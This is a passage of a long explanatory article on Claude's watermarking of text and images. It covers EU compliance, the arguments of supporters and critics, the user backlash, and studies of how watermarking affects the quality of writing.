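One layer of marking is enough in two cases, as the law firm Bristows also notes: free-form text, which needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata, and some physical products that keep their output inside a closed environment. A PNG that a user can download and post online fits neither case.

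Anthropic has described only one layer of marking for images, Content Credentials. On 11 August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reported an invisible image watermark, which would have been a second layer. But in early December, Anthropic's help page still described watermarks for text and Content Credentials for files.

The Code allows a company to use a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well as the Code requires. Until there are recognised benchmarks, documented internal tests can serve as the proof. The technology vendor Kaamel observes that Anthropic has published no tests showing that C2PA metadata alone meets that standard.

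Such a test would be hard to pass. Under the Code, a company's marks should survive ordinary handling, including screenshots and changes of file format, as far as technically feasible. Anthropic warns that a file can lose its metadata in both of these cases.

Anthropic could argue that a watermark isn't feasible for some of Claude's images. A bar chart has large areas of flat colour, where small changes are harder to hide than in a photo. That argument is weaker for images in general, because Google DeepMind already puts invisible watermarks in AI-generated pictures.

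A company can also fingerprint the pictures it produces by calculating a value from how each one looks and storing that value. A screenshot has nearly the same fingerprint as the original, so a detector could match the two. The Code allows fingerprinting only as a supplement to other methods. Anthropic hasn't announced a fingerprinting system, and the Content Checker reads only the attached credential, so it couldn't recognise a screenshot of the chart.

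Documents are easier to mark. If Claude writes a long report and saves it in a format that supports credentials, the report can have both the text watermark in its words and the signed record in its file. An SVG drawing may also have both if Claude writes the drawing instructions itself, but instructions that are mostly exact coordinates leave little room for a watermark.

The published evidence suggests that Anthropic doesn't yet meet the Code's two-layer requirement for PNG and JPG images. Anthropic may have given the authorities unpublished test results, since the Code requires companies to provide compliance documents on request but not to publish them.

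## The case for marking everything Claude writes

Anthropic added the watermark to comply with the law, but it also argues that as AI-generated content becomes more common, signals about where it came from can give people "useful context about the information they consume". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a much fuller case in *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good* (2026). Aaronson, whose 2022 scheme led to the method Claude uses, recommended that post to his readers and thanked the EU for making companies act.

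### Why readers might want to know

Sarah Fisher, a philosopher at Cardiff University who supports labelling AI content, gave CNN two examples of people who would want to know whether AI wrote something (Kaur, *What does it mean to put a 'watermark' on AI text?*). A professor grading an essay needs to know whether the student worked out the argument or handed in whatever Claude wrote. Publishers and book buyers would want to know because people value human art differently from AI output. Mowshowitz argues more generally that giving people more information is usually good, and that how they react to it is up to them.

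Gili Vidan, a historian of computing at Cornell University, compares the problem with counterfeit money. Around the 1980s, better colour printers and photocopiers made banks worry about fake notes. If people believed many notes were fake, they might doubt the real ones too, so the United States added watermarks to its banknotes. Vidan told Kaur that watermarks in AI text might help with a similar loss of trust in the media.

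But Claude's watermark shows that an AI was involved, so someone who wants to pass the text off as their own only has to remove it, whereas a forger has to add a watermark to make a banknote look genuine.

Most readers also can't check for the watermark themselves, as Stellman (2026) pointed out in late November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. For now, they benefit only if an organisation with access to Anthropic's detector, such as a newspaper or fact-checking group, checks a text and publishes the result.

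### A tool teachers have asked for

In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson described professors and teachers as "desperately seeking some tool" to find out whether an AI had written the term papers they received. In August 2026, he wrote that his academic colleagues had been begging him for one. Google was already watermarking Gemini's text, but it restricted its detector so heavily that the watermark was of little use to them.

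AI use is now very common among students. *Does 'AI-watermarking' mean the party is over for cheating students?* (Bassett, 2026) cites a UK survey from the same year in which 95% of undergraduates used AI and 94% used it in assessed work. Those figures include permitted uses, so they don't measure cheating. A survey of 303 teachers and other school staff in Wisconsin, described in Fortune (2026), found that cheating and plagiarism were common worries.

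Some editors already act on the results of AI detectors. NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI research conference, allowed AI use in position papers only for copy-editing. *Mark my words* (Hijazi, 2026) reports that the organisers screened the submissions with Pangram, a program that looks for AI-like style, and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) before peer review.

Supporters argue that a watermark would give such decisions a firmer basis. A style detector could flag someone who naturally writes like Claude, but that person's text is no more likely than anyone else's to match the watermark's secret key, and a high cut-off score keeps chance matches rare. Mowshowitz is confident that a strong positive result will almost always mean Claude was involved. In *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, the blogger Sean Goedecke also defends the watermark, but points out that watermarks and style detectors both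 give only probabilities and that Pangram may sometimes do better.

A watermark could also remain useful if AI writing loses its recognisable habits. John Kirchenbauer, who led the red and green list paper, told Arize in 2025 that the aim was to keep detection possible "as models get more fluent". Style may not become a worse clue, though. A reader of Aaronson's blog quoted an explanation of Pangram, according to which the early GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the hardest models to detect. Their developers trained them only to imitate human writing, while newer models have stronger preferences that show in their text.

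Teachers reacted more cautiously to the announcement. The education writer akesha called it "a step in the right direction" in *A watermark is not proof*, but told teachers that the watermark was not a cheating detector.

### Counting AI text and filtering training data

A watermark may be more useful for counting AI texts than for judging a single one. Daniel Susser, a philosopher at Cornell, told Kaur that it could work like testing wastewater for Covid-19, which shows how widespread the virus is without showing who has it. Hijazi also thinks watermarks may suit this kind of monitoring better than individual misconduct cases.

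Suppose researchers check 100,000 online articles and the detector flags 9,100 of them. From earlier tests, they know that it catches 60% of articles by Claude and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.) If x is the share that Claude wrote, then

0.6x + 0.001(1 − x) = 0.091

which gives x ≈ 0.15, or about 15,000 articles. The researchers can't identify the roughly 6,000 that the detector missed, but they can still estimate how many there are. The estimate would be too low if people had started removing the watermark more often since the tests.

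AI developers could use the same kind of check to remove marked pages from their training data. Language models learn from huge collections of online text, and generative AI can "poison" itself as more of that text comes from AI, according to Scientific American's *Tech Companies' New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn't Enough*. A developer would lose very little by wrongly discarding one web page in a thousand, so mistakes would matter much less here than in a classroom, where wrongly accusing one student in a thousand does serious harm.

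Claude's watermark would solve only part of this problem, because Anthropic's key can detect only Claude's text and other developers would need access to the detector. Anthropic doesn't mention this use in its explanation of the watermark.

If a developer trains a model on marked text, that model may pick up the pattern. Kirchenbauer described the watermark to Arize as "sticky" for this reason. In principle, Anthropic could use the pattern to find out whether another company had trained a model on Claude's answers without permission. Hijazi calls this a potential application rather than an established one, and notes that if another model inherits the pattern, a detected watermark is weaker evidence that the text came directly from Claude.

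### The cost of adding the watermark

Even a modest benefit can justify marking everything if marking costs almost nothing. Mowshowitz puts the cost of marking each additional text very close to zero, and the tiny slowdown in the *Nature* experiments supports this. Mowshowitz and Anthropic also say that marking doesn't reduce the quality of the text, though many writers dispute this.

Watermarking can also bring suspicion on someone who uses Claude in a perfectly acceptable way, if a detector flags the result. Mowshowitz accepts that this will sometimes happen but expects people to get used to it quickly. He advises worried writers to run their own text through the detector first, but most of them can't do that yet.

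### People who set out to deceive

The main objection to the watermark's usefulness is that the people readers most want to catch can avoid it. Two years before Anthropic's announcement, when OpenAI was considering a watermark for ChatGPT, Willison (2024) argued that someone determined to cheat could choose one of the many capable models without one. More companies have since promised to mark their output, but people can still run downloaded models on their own computers without a watermark.

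People can also remove the watermark from Claude's text. Aaronson calls this the central technical drawback of schemes like his. Hijazi describes a July 2026 preprint in which researchers removed the signal of a reference version of SynthID-Text in 58 of 59 cases, though that version may differ from Claude's. Developers already offer free tools that they say remove AI watermarks, but Teaching with Machines, an education newsletter, considers it an open question whether these tools work on Claude's.

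How much this matters depends on who is trying to deceive people. Aaronson told Axios that cheating was probably the most common use of language models but not the most serious, and that he worried more about uses such as Russian intelligence filling online discussions with propaganda. But an intelligence agency has the staff and money to avoid a watermark, while a student rushing to finish an essay may not think about it. Danylo Yakymenko, a commenter on Aaronson's post, objected that watermarks "don't stop any real criminals".

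In January 2024, the think tank Brookings recommended making watermarks harder to evade, with the more modest goal of letting people identify most AI-generated content. It expected watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high. By that standard, Claude's watermark could succeed with homework and routine web articles even if it never caught a propaganda campaign.

### What a clean result is worth

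A deceiver who avoids the watermark can show the clean test result to a teacher or editor as proof that they wrote the text themselves. Mowshowitz lists this among his main concerns, because people may come to trust a test that fails exactly when someone has a reason to cheat it. In Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a philosopher fears that technically skilled users would escape suspicion more easily than they do now. Bassett warns teachers of "a sense of false security", and Ziv (2026) makes a similar argument in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*.

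A clean result is some evidence of human writing, but often not much. Suppose a teacher has 200 suspicious essays, and AI wrote half of them. The detector flags 40 of the AI essays and none of the human ones. It misses the other 60 AI essays because they came from other models or lost their watermark. AI therefore wrote 60 of the 160 essays with a clean result, so the probability that AI wrote any one of them falls only from 50% to 37.5%.

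If the teacher could check for every major company's watermark and catch 90 of the 100, the figure would fall to about 9%. A clean result would then be much more reassuring on average, but also more valuable to a student who knew how to fake one. That student would get a clean result whether or not AI wrote the essay, so their result wouldn't be evidence either way.

### Mowshowitz's replies

Mowshowitz expects that the extra effort will deter most people. He points to Pangram, which is open to everyone. In theory, anyone could keep changing an AI text until Pangram classed it as human, but he observes that almost nobody does and that people "just… get caught". Aaronson similarly told Axios that most students who cheat are "pretty low effort", since otherwise they would do the work.

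Both are informal observations by people who have seen a lot of AI text, and neither includes a count. They also leave out anyone who got past Pangram, since those people wouldn't be among the ones caught. Hijazi describes an industry of "humanisers", services that rework AI text to get it past detectors, so at least some people make the effort or pay for it. If removal tools become reliable and easy to use, the effort involved will deter fewer people.

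Restricted access to Anthropic's detector supports Mowshowitz's argument. Without the detector, as Hijazi notes, nobody can be sure they have removed the watermark. A public detector would be more useful to teachers, but it would also let people check whether they had removed the watermark. It would also encourage people to train tools against it, as Alex Cui, chief technology officer of the detection company GPTZero, warned in remarks reported in Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026).

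Mowshowitz also argues that removing the watermark shows clear intent to deceive, which he considers far worse than the original use of AI. Many teachers would probably share this moral judgement, but it helps them only if they can prove that the student removed the watermark. A clean result looks the same whether the student removed the watermark, used a model without one or wrote every word. Honest editing can also remove a watermark, as Anthropic acknowledges. The teacher would need other evidence, such as an earlier draft that still had the watermark.

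His remaining reply is that other detectors will still work. He expects that after the kind of watermark removal he has in mind, Pangram would still recognise the text as AI-written and human readers would notice too. Hijazi points out that tools designed to fool style detectors often disrupt watermarks as well, so the same tool might defeat both.

Some institutions wouldn't have that second check anyway. Bassett reports that a growing number have stopped using AI detection software because of concerns about accuracy, bias and fairness. Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* describes universities that have banned, disabled or discouraged such software.

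If style detectors do catch most of these people, it is less clear what the watermark adds. Goedecke thinks it will catch nobody who now gets away with passing off AI text as their own, since a suspicious reader could already have used Pangram. The watermark could make the biggest difference at a university that rejects style detectors but would accept a match with Anthropic's key as evidence. That university would also have the least protection against a student whose AI-written work wrongly comes back clean.

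## The objections users and writers raised

Users began objecting to Claude's watermark before Anthropic had explained how it worked. On the help page that reporters found around 11 August, Anthropic wrote only that Claude would embed an "imperceptible watermark" in its text and that technical details would follow.

### Guesses about hidden characters

The technology writer John Gruber called the page "infuriatingly opaque" that day in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’ Without Explaining How Claude Marks* (2026). He guessed that Claude would insert invisible characters into its text. These would count toward length limits on social networks, and anyone who quoted the text would copy them into their own writing. Gruber had also seen a Reddit thread that came close to describing the real method, a pattern in word choice, but he couldn't reconcile that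 method with Anthropic's statement that the watermark left the quality of the text unchanged.

Other writers were also guessing at how the watermark worked. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All*, the hosts of the site's podcast had wondered about invisible characters and metadata. The blogger Manton Reece doubted that a watermark could work in a short quotation, but added that "how it really works is a secret" (Reece).

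By 13 August, some critics were more concerned that users had no choice. In *Claude is marking its text* (2026), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told readers that they hadn't opted in, couldn't see the mark and couldn't turn it off. The same day, Michael Lopp, an author who paid for Claude's Max plan, wrote that he was getting ready to cancel it (*No way to opt out*, Rands in Repose, 2026). Dozens of people had posted on X since 10 August that they had already cancelled, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates*.

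Anthropic's explanation of 14 August ruled out hidden characters, but it made some critics angrier. Gruber had thought hidden characters were the only way to watermark text without changing the words, and he now learned that the watermark was in the words. He responded the next day with a much longer attack, Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, much of it about damage to the prose. The investor and writer M.G. Siegler hadn't been very concerned when he assumed the watermark used hidden characters, but in *You Gotta Fight For Your Write* he called the actual method "fairly insane". Lopp updated his post to say that Anthropic had confirmed there was no opt-out.

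The developer Guillaume Meyer dislikes the way Claude marks text and would prefer signed metadata. In protest, he released a tool that he says removes the watermark. The law professor Lilian Edwards reports that he doesn't want to help fraudsters (Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*).

### A feature the customer can't turn off

Gruber accepts that a language model has to balance speed, cost and quality, because he benefits from all three, but he gets nothing from the watermark. He calls it "patently offensive" that anything other than his own needs affects text a model writes for him. He adds that users can no longer tell whether Claude wrote "bananas" instead of "pineapple" because it fitted better or because the watermarking key favoured it. Without the watermark, though, an ordinary random draw would have settled a close choice like that.

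Siegler objects most to Claude marking its answers in private conversations, which only the user will ever read. He would mind less if Anthropic only wanted to identify people who publish whole essays written by AI. He used a similar method himself as a reporter, putting small changes into his stories to catch anyone who copied a scoop without crediting him.

Eleanor Berger, whose comment Mowshowitz quotes, objects on principle to altering output for a purpose that doesn't serve the customer, "even if it's harmless", though the watermark itself doesn't worry Berger. Berger compares watermarking to digital rights management (DRM), the copy protection that companies build into games, films and e-books. A person can support copyright and still not want to pay for software that enforces it against them. More changes of this kind would push Berger towards open models, which people can run themselves.

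Mowshowitz replies that every AI model results from thousands or millions of decisions, many of which have nothing to do with what a particular customer wants. Some meet legal requirements and others prevent harm. He thinks people ignore these decisions until one attracts attention. He also rejects the comparison with DRM, which can slow down a computer or stop buyers from using what they paid for.

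The first reply works well against Gruber, since no commercial model has ever served only its user's needs. The second doesn't really answer Berger, who had already granted that the watermark might be harmless. The watermark does resemble copy protection, because in both cases the customer pays for a product with a feature that exists for other people's benefit. It also differs from most of the design decisions Mowshowitz has in mind. If Claude refuses a request, the user sees the refusal and can go elsewhere, but the watermark stays in the text and someone may later use it as evidence against the user.

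An opt-out would address most of this objection, but Lopp found none on any plan, including those for large companies. Supporters of the watermark would be unlikely to accept one, because students who wanted to hand in essays written by Claude would use it. A narrower option would be to leave private chats unmarked and mark only text that leaves the app. Anthropic would then need a way to add the watermark afterwards, because the software applies it while Claude is generating the text.

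### Suspicion of people who only wanted help

The developer James Padolsey, whom Gruber quotes at length, argues that the watermark will mostly hurt honest people by casting suspicion on ordinary users. He says nobody objects to calculators or spellcheckers, and he sees no principled reason to become suspicious once a tool can write a whole sentence. He calls that distinction "a moral premium placed on difficulty itself". The watermark covers harmless help as well as ghostwriting, but a determined person can remove it by rewriting enough of the text, so he expects people who set out to deceive to be the most likely to escape suspicion.

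Several customers described work that fits this argument:

- Lopp wrote his new book himself but used Claude for editing, research and organising data. He has no objection to a watermark in the code Claude writes for him, because he doesn't claim to have written it.
- Richard Echols, an AI consultant in Georgia, uses Claude to produce documentation for businesses. He cancelled partly because the watermark could appear in material he had written himself and asked Claude only to edit.
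- Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, uses AI for code reviews and translations. He feared that a mark in a client's code could raise questions about authorship or lead to contract penalties.
- Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, worried about universities and employers with strict AI rules, where a mark could remain after Claude had only translated a text or corrected its citations. His account is in a Chinese retelling of the Business Insider report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026).

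Lawyers have a similar worry. Holland & Hart's *Claude leaves a mark* quotes Mauro Messias, an attorney and engineer, who expects the watermark to "get lawyers in trouble". The firm advises lawyers to keep using AI responsibly, document how they used it, and check every statement of fact and law.

The philosopher writing in Monash Lens supports more transparency but shares part of the concern. If a researcher who isn't a native English speaker asked Claude to put hard-won findings into fluent English, the paper would carry the same kind of watermark as a LinkedIn post of familiar productivity tips written by Claude.

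Readers' comments under Lopp's post suggest that the risk to his reputation is real. One reader compared any AI text in a creative work to watered-down beer. Lopp replied that he never uses AI for writing, only for proofreading. That might reassure this reader but not another, who gets frustrated on learning that AI has "barely grazed" a book and counts editing as a problem too. The watermark would give the second reader accurate and relevant information. It would be unfair to Lopp only if readers took it as a sign that Claude had written the book.

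Edwards considers such mistakes a problem of social norms rather than Anthropic's fault. She advises anyone whose reputation couldn't survive a Claude watermark not to use Claude, even for part of the work. Steve Hargadon, who uses AI to write, doesn't mind being identified. In *Go Ahead and Watermark* (2026), he compares Claude to a camera that sets the exposure while the photographer decides where to point it. He argues that a mark shows he used a tool, but not whether he was thinking.

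Hargadon can wait for readers to accept that view, but Rajtmajer has clients and contracts now, and a freelancer can't easily persuade a client to change its rules.

As a workaround, Mowshowitz and several Slashdot readers suggest asking Claude for a list of errors and correcting them by hand, which leaves none of Claude's text in the document. This takes more time, and another Slashdot reader asked whether retyping a correction the AI found gives a text any more soul. The workaround is also less useful for translation, where Claude chooses every word.

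Mowshowitz concedes that style detectors have one advantage here, agreeing with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Pangram is good at not flagging human writing that an AI has only lightly changed. That supports Padolsey's worry, although Anthropic says a light proofread may also leave too little of the watermark to detect.

### Reasons to keep AI use private

Some writers don't want readers to know they used AI at all, even if readers would understand exactly how they used it. Edwards describes fiction writers who fear that a misleading mark could wreck their reputations at a time of strong feeling against AI "slop". MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* says that for casual users, AI has gone from "hidden superpower to potential liability".

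The best argument for these writers is that they often have no duty to disclose that they used Claude. The AI Act's labelling rule for published text covers matters of public interest, so it wouldn't normally apply to a novel or a private letter. Novelists rarely list every change an editor suggested, and one might reasonably keep quiet about asking Claude for a better synonym, but the watermark could reveal that help.

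Mowshowitz has little sympathy for these objections. He argues that using people's work without crediting them is wrong, and that AIs should also get credit where it is due, even though few people regard them as people. A Reddit user quoted in Monash Lens wrote that the only reason to avoid watermarks is "to lie to people". On Slashdot, one reader said that woodworkers are happy to say they use a lathe, and another replied that only the quality of the table matters.

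These replies are strongest when someone has asked about AI use, and weaker when nobody has asked and nothing depends on the answer. In the first case, a novelist who promised a publisher not to use AI would be breaking that promise with or without a watermark. Siegler would prefer writers to disclose their AI use but isn't sure anyone should force them to. Pseudonymous writers also fear that the watermark could reveal their identity, but Anthropic says it contains nothing about the user.

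### How Anthropic broke the news

Gruber objects that Anthropic's first announcement didn't explain how Claude marks text, even though the help page was called "How Claude marks AI-generated content". He says Anthropic could have ruled out hidden characters in one sentence, as it did three days later. Anthropic then put the explanation on a different website from the help page.

Lopp, who has dealt with EU regulations, could guess at the pressure on Anthropic but still called the announcement "tone-deaf, clumsy, and alarming". He complained that the whole burden fell on users and that Anthropic had not promised notice before it started marking the older models. Anthropic has since added a list of marked models to the help page, which partly answers him, but the list doesn't include each model's start date for marking.

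Edwards, by contrast, calls Anthropic "admirably upfront" about what a detected mark means. She is right, because the company warned early on that a mark is "not fully conclusive" and that Claude may not be the original author. Gruber is also right that Anthropic at first left out the method.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had no good way to announce the watermarking, because a louder announcement would have tied it even more closely to Anthropic's name and the quiet one made people suspicious. That may explain why Anthropic didn't hold a product launch, but not why it left out details. A few more sentences on the same page would have prevented several days of guessing. They wouldn't have satisfied Gruber, who objected more strongly once he knew how the watermark worked.

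The word "watermark" may have made the reaction worse. Shoshannah Tekofsky, another commenter Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that it makes people think of stock photos with ugly patterns across them. Mowshowitz doubts that any other name would have been received better.

### Distrust of Anthropic and fear of being caught

Mowshowitz believes the anger comes mainly from hostility to Anthropic, which he calls "Anthropic Derangement Syndrome", and he points out that Google had watermarked Gemini's text for two years without a similar outcry. He also believes that many critics want to pass off AI writing as their own, often without fully admitting it to themselves. He supports these claims about motives with examples rather than measurements.

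Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that some users openly said they didn't want clients or teachers to detect their AI-generated work. Some people who announced cancellations also cited an unrelated news story about the chief executive's family.

But neither motive fits the best-known critics very well. Gruber wrote that he had never used Claude, so he had no Claude text to hide. Lopp had been a happy Max plan customer and said publicly how he used Claude. Berger wasn't worried about the watermark at all. Mowshowitz himself cites a quick survey suggesting that most of the concern came from doubts that the method leaves the text unharmed.

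Google's text watermark may have drawn less criticism for another reason. Siegler suspects that fewer people use Gemini for writing, and notes that Google presented its watermark mainly as a tool for images, video and audio. Gruber also attacked Google's text watermark in his August post, but only after Claude's had caught his attention.

### How large the backlash was

Surveys from before the announcement found broad support for identifying AI content. Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* reports on a July and August 2025 survey that asked 1,509 US adults whether they favoured requiring clear labels on content that AI had generated or heavily modified. JUST Capital's *Why 93% of Investors Support AI Watermarking* reports that in spring 2026, 81% of the American public and 93% of investors said companies should use a watermark to indicate AI-generated content.

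Neither result shows how people feel about Claude's watermark. A clear label is visible to readers, unlike the watermark, and Verasight's question did not cover light editing, the use that worried Lopp and Echols most. Someone could support labels on AI articles and still object to an invisible mark in their own proofread letter.

The AI Report, a newsletter, asked its readers whether the announcement made them less likely to use Claude (Lawson (2026), in *Claude AI Watermark*). Of the 187 who answered, 56.68% said yes and 43.32% said no. Those who said yes mostly worried about work for clients or with colleagues. The readers chose whether to take part, so they may not represent Claude's users. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7 points, too wide to rule out an even split. The poll also measured intentions, and people who say they are less likely to use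 a product often keep using it.

There is little evidence of actual cancellations. Business Insider interviewed four people who said they had left, some of whom provided confirmation. Anthropic told the outlet it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement. The company has an interest in saying so and gave no figures, but a few dozen posts on X don't disprove it. Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, in addition to individual subscribers. Gizmodo thought the cancellations might be "a blip", and Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) found no evidence of a significant loss of subscribers.

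Both articles appeared within days of the explanation, too early to show whether customers left when their plans came up for renewal. Complaints were still appearing in mid-September, when InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026) listed hidden marking first among the reasons for leaving Claude. It also listed usage limits and restrictions on other companies' AI agents, but gave no figures for how many users left for each reason. No published figures on subscriptions, usage or revenue show that Anthropic has lost a significant number of customers because of the watermark.

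## Does the watermark make Claude's writing worse?

Mathematically, the watermark should not make Claude's writing worse if Claude uses the non-distortionary form of SynthID-Text, though many writers think any watermark in the words must do so. Tests of that form on other models have found little or no loss of quality, but nobody outside Anthropic has compared Claude's text with and without the watermark.

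### Why critics expect worse writing

In an August article in Daring Fireball, Gruber claims that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" express the same general idea, but one will suit a particular passage better. He wants a language model to choose the best word every time, within the limits of speed and cost. Watermarking makes the model choose some words for a different purpose, so he concludes that it must sometimes choose a worse one. In his view, marked text is worse "by definition", and the only open question is how much worse.

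404 Media made the same objection to Anthropic's example of "overcast" and "grey", arguing that the choice sometimes matters and that a human author could have many reasons for preferring one word over the other.

Anyone who cares about writing will accept that some words are better than others in a given place. But the watermark doesn't make Claude choose the better word less often, so the argument that it makes Claude's writing worse fails.

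### Claude already chose its words at random

Suppose "overcast" is the better word, and the model gives it a probability of 55% and "grey" 45%. Claude will write "grey" 45% of the time without a watermark and, averaged over keys, just as often with a non-distortionary one. Goedecke thinks critics imagine that the unmarked model would have written "overcast" and that the watermark changed it to "grey". Aaronson similarly argues that there was never an original document for the watermark to spoil, only "a cloud of probabilities" from which the software draws one version.

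The same reasoning applies to a reader who cares a lot about the choice of word. Suppose an editor would give "overcast" 10 points and "grey" 6. Without a watermark, the average is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 6 = 8.2 points. A watermark that leaves both probabilities unchanged also leaves the average at 8.2, and the average would stay unchanged for any other scores too. The defence therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's remark that the choice hardly matters to readers, which critics could easily attack.

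Gruber answered some of this in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*. He knows that models choose words at random, and he agrees that always taking the most likely word makes prose worse. His remaining objection is that the watermark's randomness is meant to make the text detectable, rather than to improve it as ordinary randomness does.

But a random number affects a sentence the same way regardless of why it was drawn. The variety Gruber values comes from the temperature setting, which the watermark does not change. Daniel Jalkut, whose reply Gruber links to, was among those who argued that only the source of the randomness changes. Gruber hopes this is true but considers it "highly unlikely", and he thinks Anthropic would have published examples if it could prove this.

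His point about temperature also weakens his original argument, which depends on the model's most likely word being the best one. If that were true, a temperature of zero would produce the best prose. The probabilities estimate how likely each word is to come next, which is only a rough guide to which word is best.

Anthropic says code often has to be exact, and Gruber's other argument is that good prose is just as exact. But the published method treats the two alike, leaving near-certain words alone in both. If Claude gives the perfect word only a 55% probability, it will often choose a different word even without a watermark.

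The complaint about the watermark may be a reason to distrust AI prose in general. 404 Media's writer was angry about the watermark at first but realised while drafting that the real complaint was about AI-generated text. Dan Moren of the website Six Colors asked why anyone who cares so much about word choice would have an AI write for them. Gruber replied that he reads chatbots' answers every day and wants them to be clear and pleasant to read.

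### When the critics would be right

Mowshowitz calls the critics' intuition good but wrong here. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, any watermark would have to change that answer, probably for the worse.

The critics would also be right about a distortionary watermark. Gruber described Claude's method as red and green word lists, which do change the probabilities. A reader of Aaronson's blog traced the mistake to the interactive explainer Gruber had recommended, which mainly demonstrates that kind of scheme. The editor's points show the difference:

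| Method | Chance of "overcast" | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 55% | 8.20 |
| SynthID-Text, one round, two competitors | 55% | 8.20 |
| SynthID-Text, one round, three competitors | 54.4% | 8.18 |
| Red and green lists (δ = 2) | 53.6% | 8.14 |

These losses are tiny, but they can add up over a long answer. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on medical questions, where one wrong word can change a diagnosis. The researchers gave open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams and varied the number of competitors in each SynthID-Text match. The table shows four of the six models in this part of the study; the other two barely changed at any watermark strength.

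| Model | Correct without watermark | With two competitors | With the strongest setting listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 71.7% | 48.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.5% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 73.8% | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| UltraMedical-70B | 86.6% | 87.0% | 63.1% |

Accuracy stayed close to normal in the non-distortionary setting, which had two competitors. Three of the four models did much worse in the stronger settings, which had four to six.

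Accuracy scores also missed some of the damage. Rieff and colleagues had another AI model look for errors in the explanations, and checked its judgements against a physician's. On Phi-4, a strong SynthID-Text watermark raised the share of answers that were correct but had faulty explanations from 11.4% to 26.3%. The marked texts included invented drug names such as "Pentaprazole" (the real drug is pantoprazole). At weaker settings, including the one with two competitors, the rate of confident errors on Phi-4 stayed close to that of the unmarked model.

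Claude's watermark probably uses two competitors, but more would make it easier to detect. With two, the detector caught between 23% and 91% of marked answers, depending on the model, while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. On most of the models, catching 99% required a distortionary setting. If regulators demanded much more reliable detection, Anthropic might have to accept worse text.

### The same key for many answers

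The watermark preserves the probabilities only on average over all possible keys, and a particular key can make a word much more or less likely at one point in a text. Willett (2026), in *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking*, doesn't consider this a loss of quality, because an ordinary random number generator is even more extreme. Once it draws a number, one word has a 100% chance and every other word has none. Someone who reads a single answer has no reason to prefer one source of randomness to the other.

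The difference appears when people compare several answers. Suppose Claude answers the same question twice and both answers reach the words "today was cold and". Without a watermark, the next word will be the same in both answers 50.5% of the time. With one tournament round and the same key, this rises to about 57%. With the 30 rounds used in most of the *Nature* experiments, it exceeds 95%. (These figures apply the published method to the example with "overcast" and "grey", and Claude's settings may differ.)

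The two answers will still diverge eventually, because a long text has many such choices and one different word changes the context for the next few. But a user who asks Claude to try again in the hope of a new idea may get less variety than before, which is the only drawback for users that the theory predicts.

A fixed key could also give Claude new verbal habits. If the key favours a slightly awkward word after a common four-word phrase, it will favour that word in everyone's text. It is just as likely to favour a better word, but readers tend to notice an odd word that keeps recurring. Changing the key regularly would limit the problem.

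Rieff and colleagues found a sign that using a fixed key can worsen a model's answers. They tested DipMark, another watermark that preserves the probabilities on average, with a single key. The share of Phi-4's answers that were correct but badly explained rose by 3.6 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. Most of DipMark's other effects in the study were small.

### Google's tests with users and raters

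The largest test of SynthID-Text's effect on quality took place in Gemini, Google's chatbot. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of users' requests to a model with the watermark and an equal number to the same model without it. They compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for about 20 million answers. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Chance could easily explain both differences.

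This is really one result, because both rates are shares of the ratings users gave. When one rises, the other has to fall. It is also less precise than 20 million answers might suggest, since most people don't rate most answers, and the main article doesn't give the number of ratings. If users had rated 1% of the answers, and 80% of the ratings were positive, the test could have missed a real difference of about a third of a percentage point. (Both percentages are invented.)

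Gruber calls the ratings "absolutely worthless" as a measure of writing quality. He wouldn't give an answer a thumbs-down for using "bananas" instead of "pineapple", even if "pineapple" was the better word. He is right that such ratings miss small differences in style. They would reveal a serious fault, such as a programming error that made the watermark produce strange words or endless repetition, but they can't show a loss of variety because each user rates one answer at a time.

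Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller test that addresses part of this criticism. Raters saw marked and unmarked answers to the same question side by side. The small model Gemma 7B wrote the answers, and the 3,000 questions came from a collection of requests for simple explanations. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality, whether or not the researchers counted ties. Google published the answers and ratings.

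404 Media noticed that in one pair of these answers, one had "respiratory failure" where the other had "cessation of breathing". These phrases aren't equivalent, but two unmarked answers would also differ in places like this, so the pair doesn't show that the watermark made either one worse. A stronger objection is that short explanations by a small model are weak evidence about fiction or essays, and that none of the five questions was about style.

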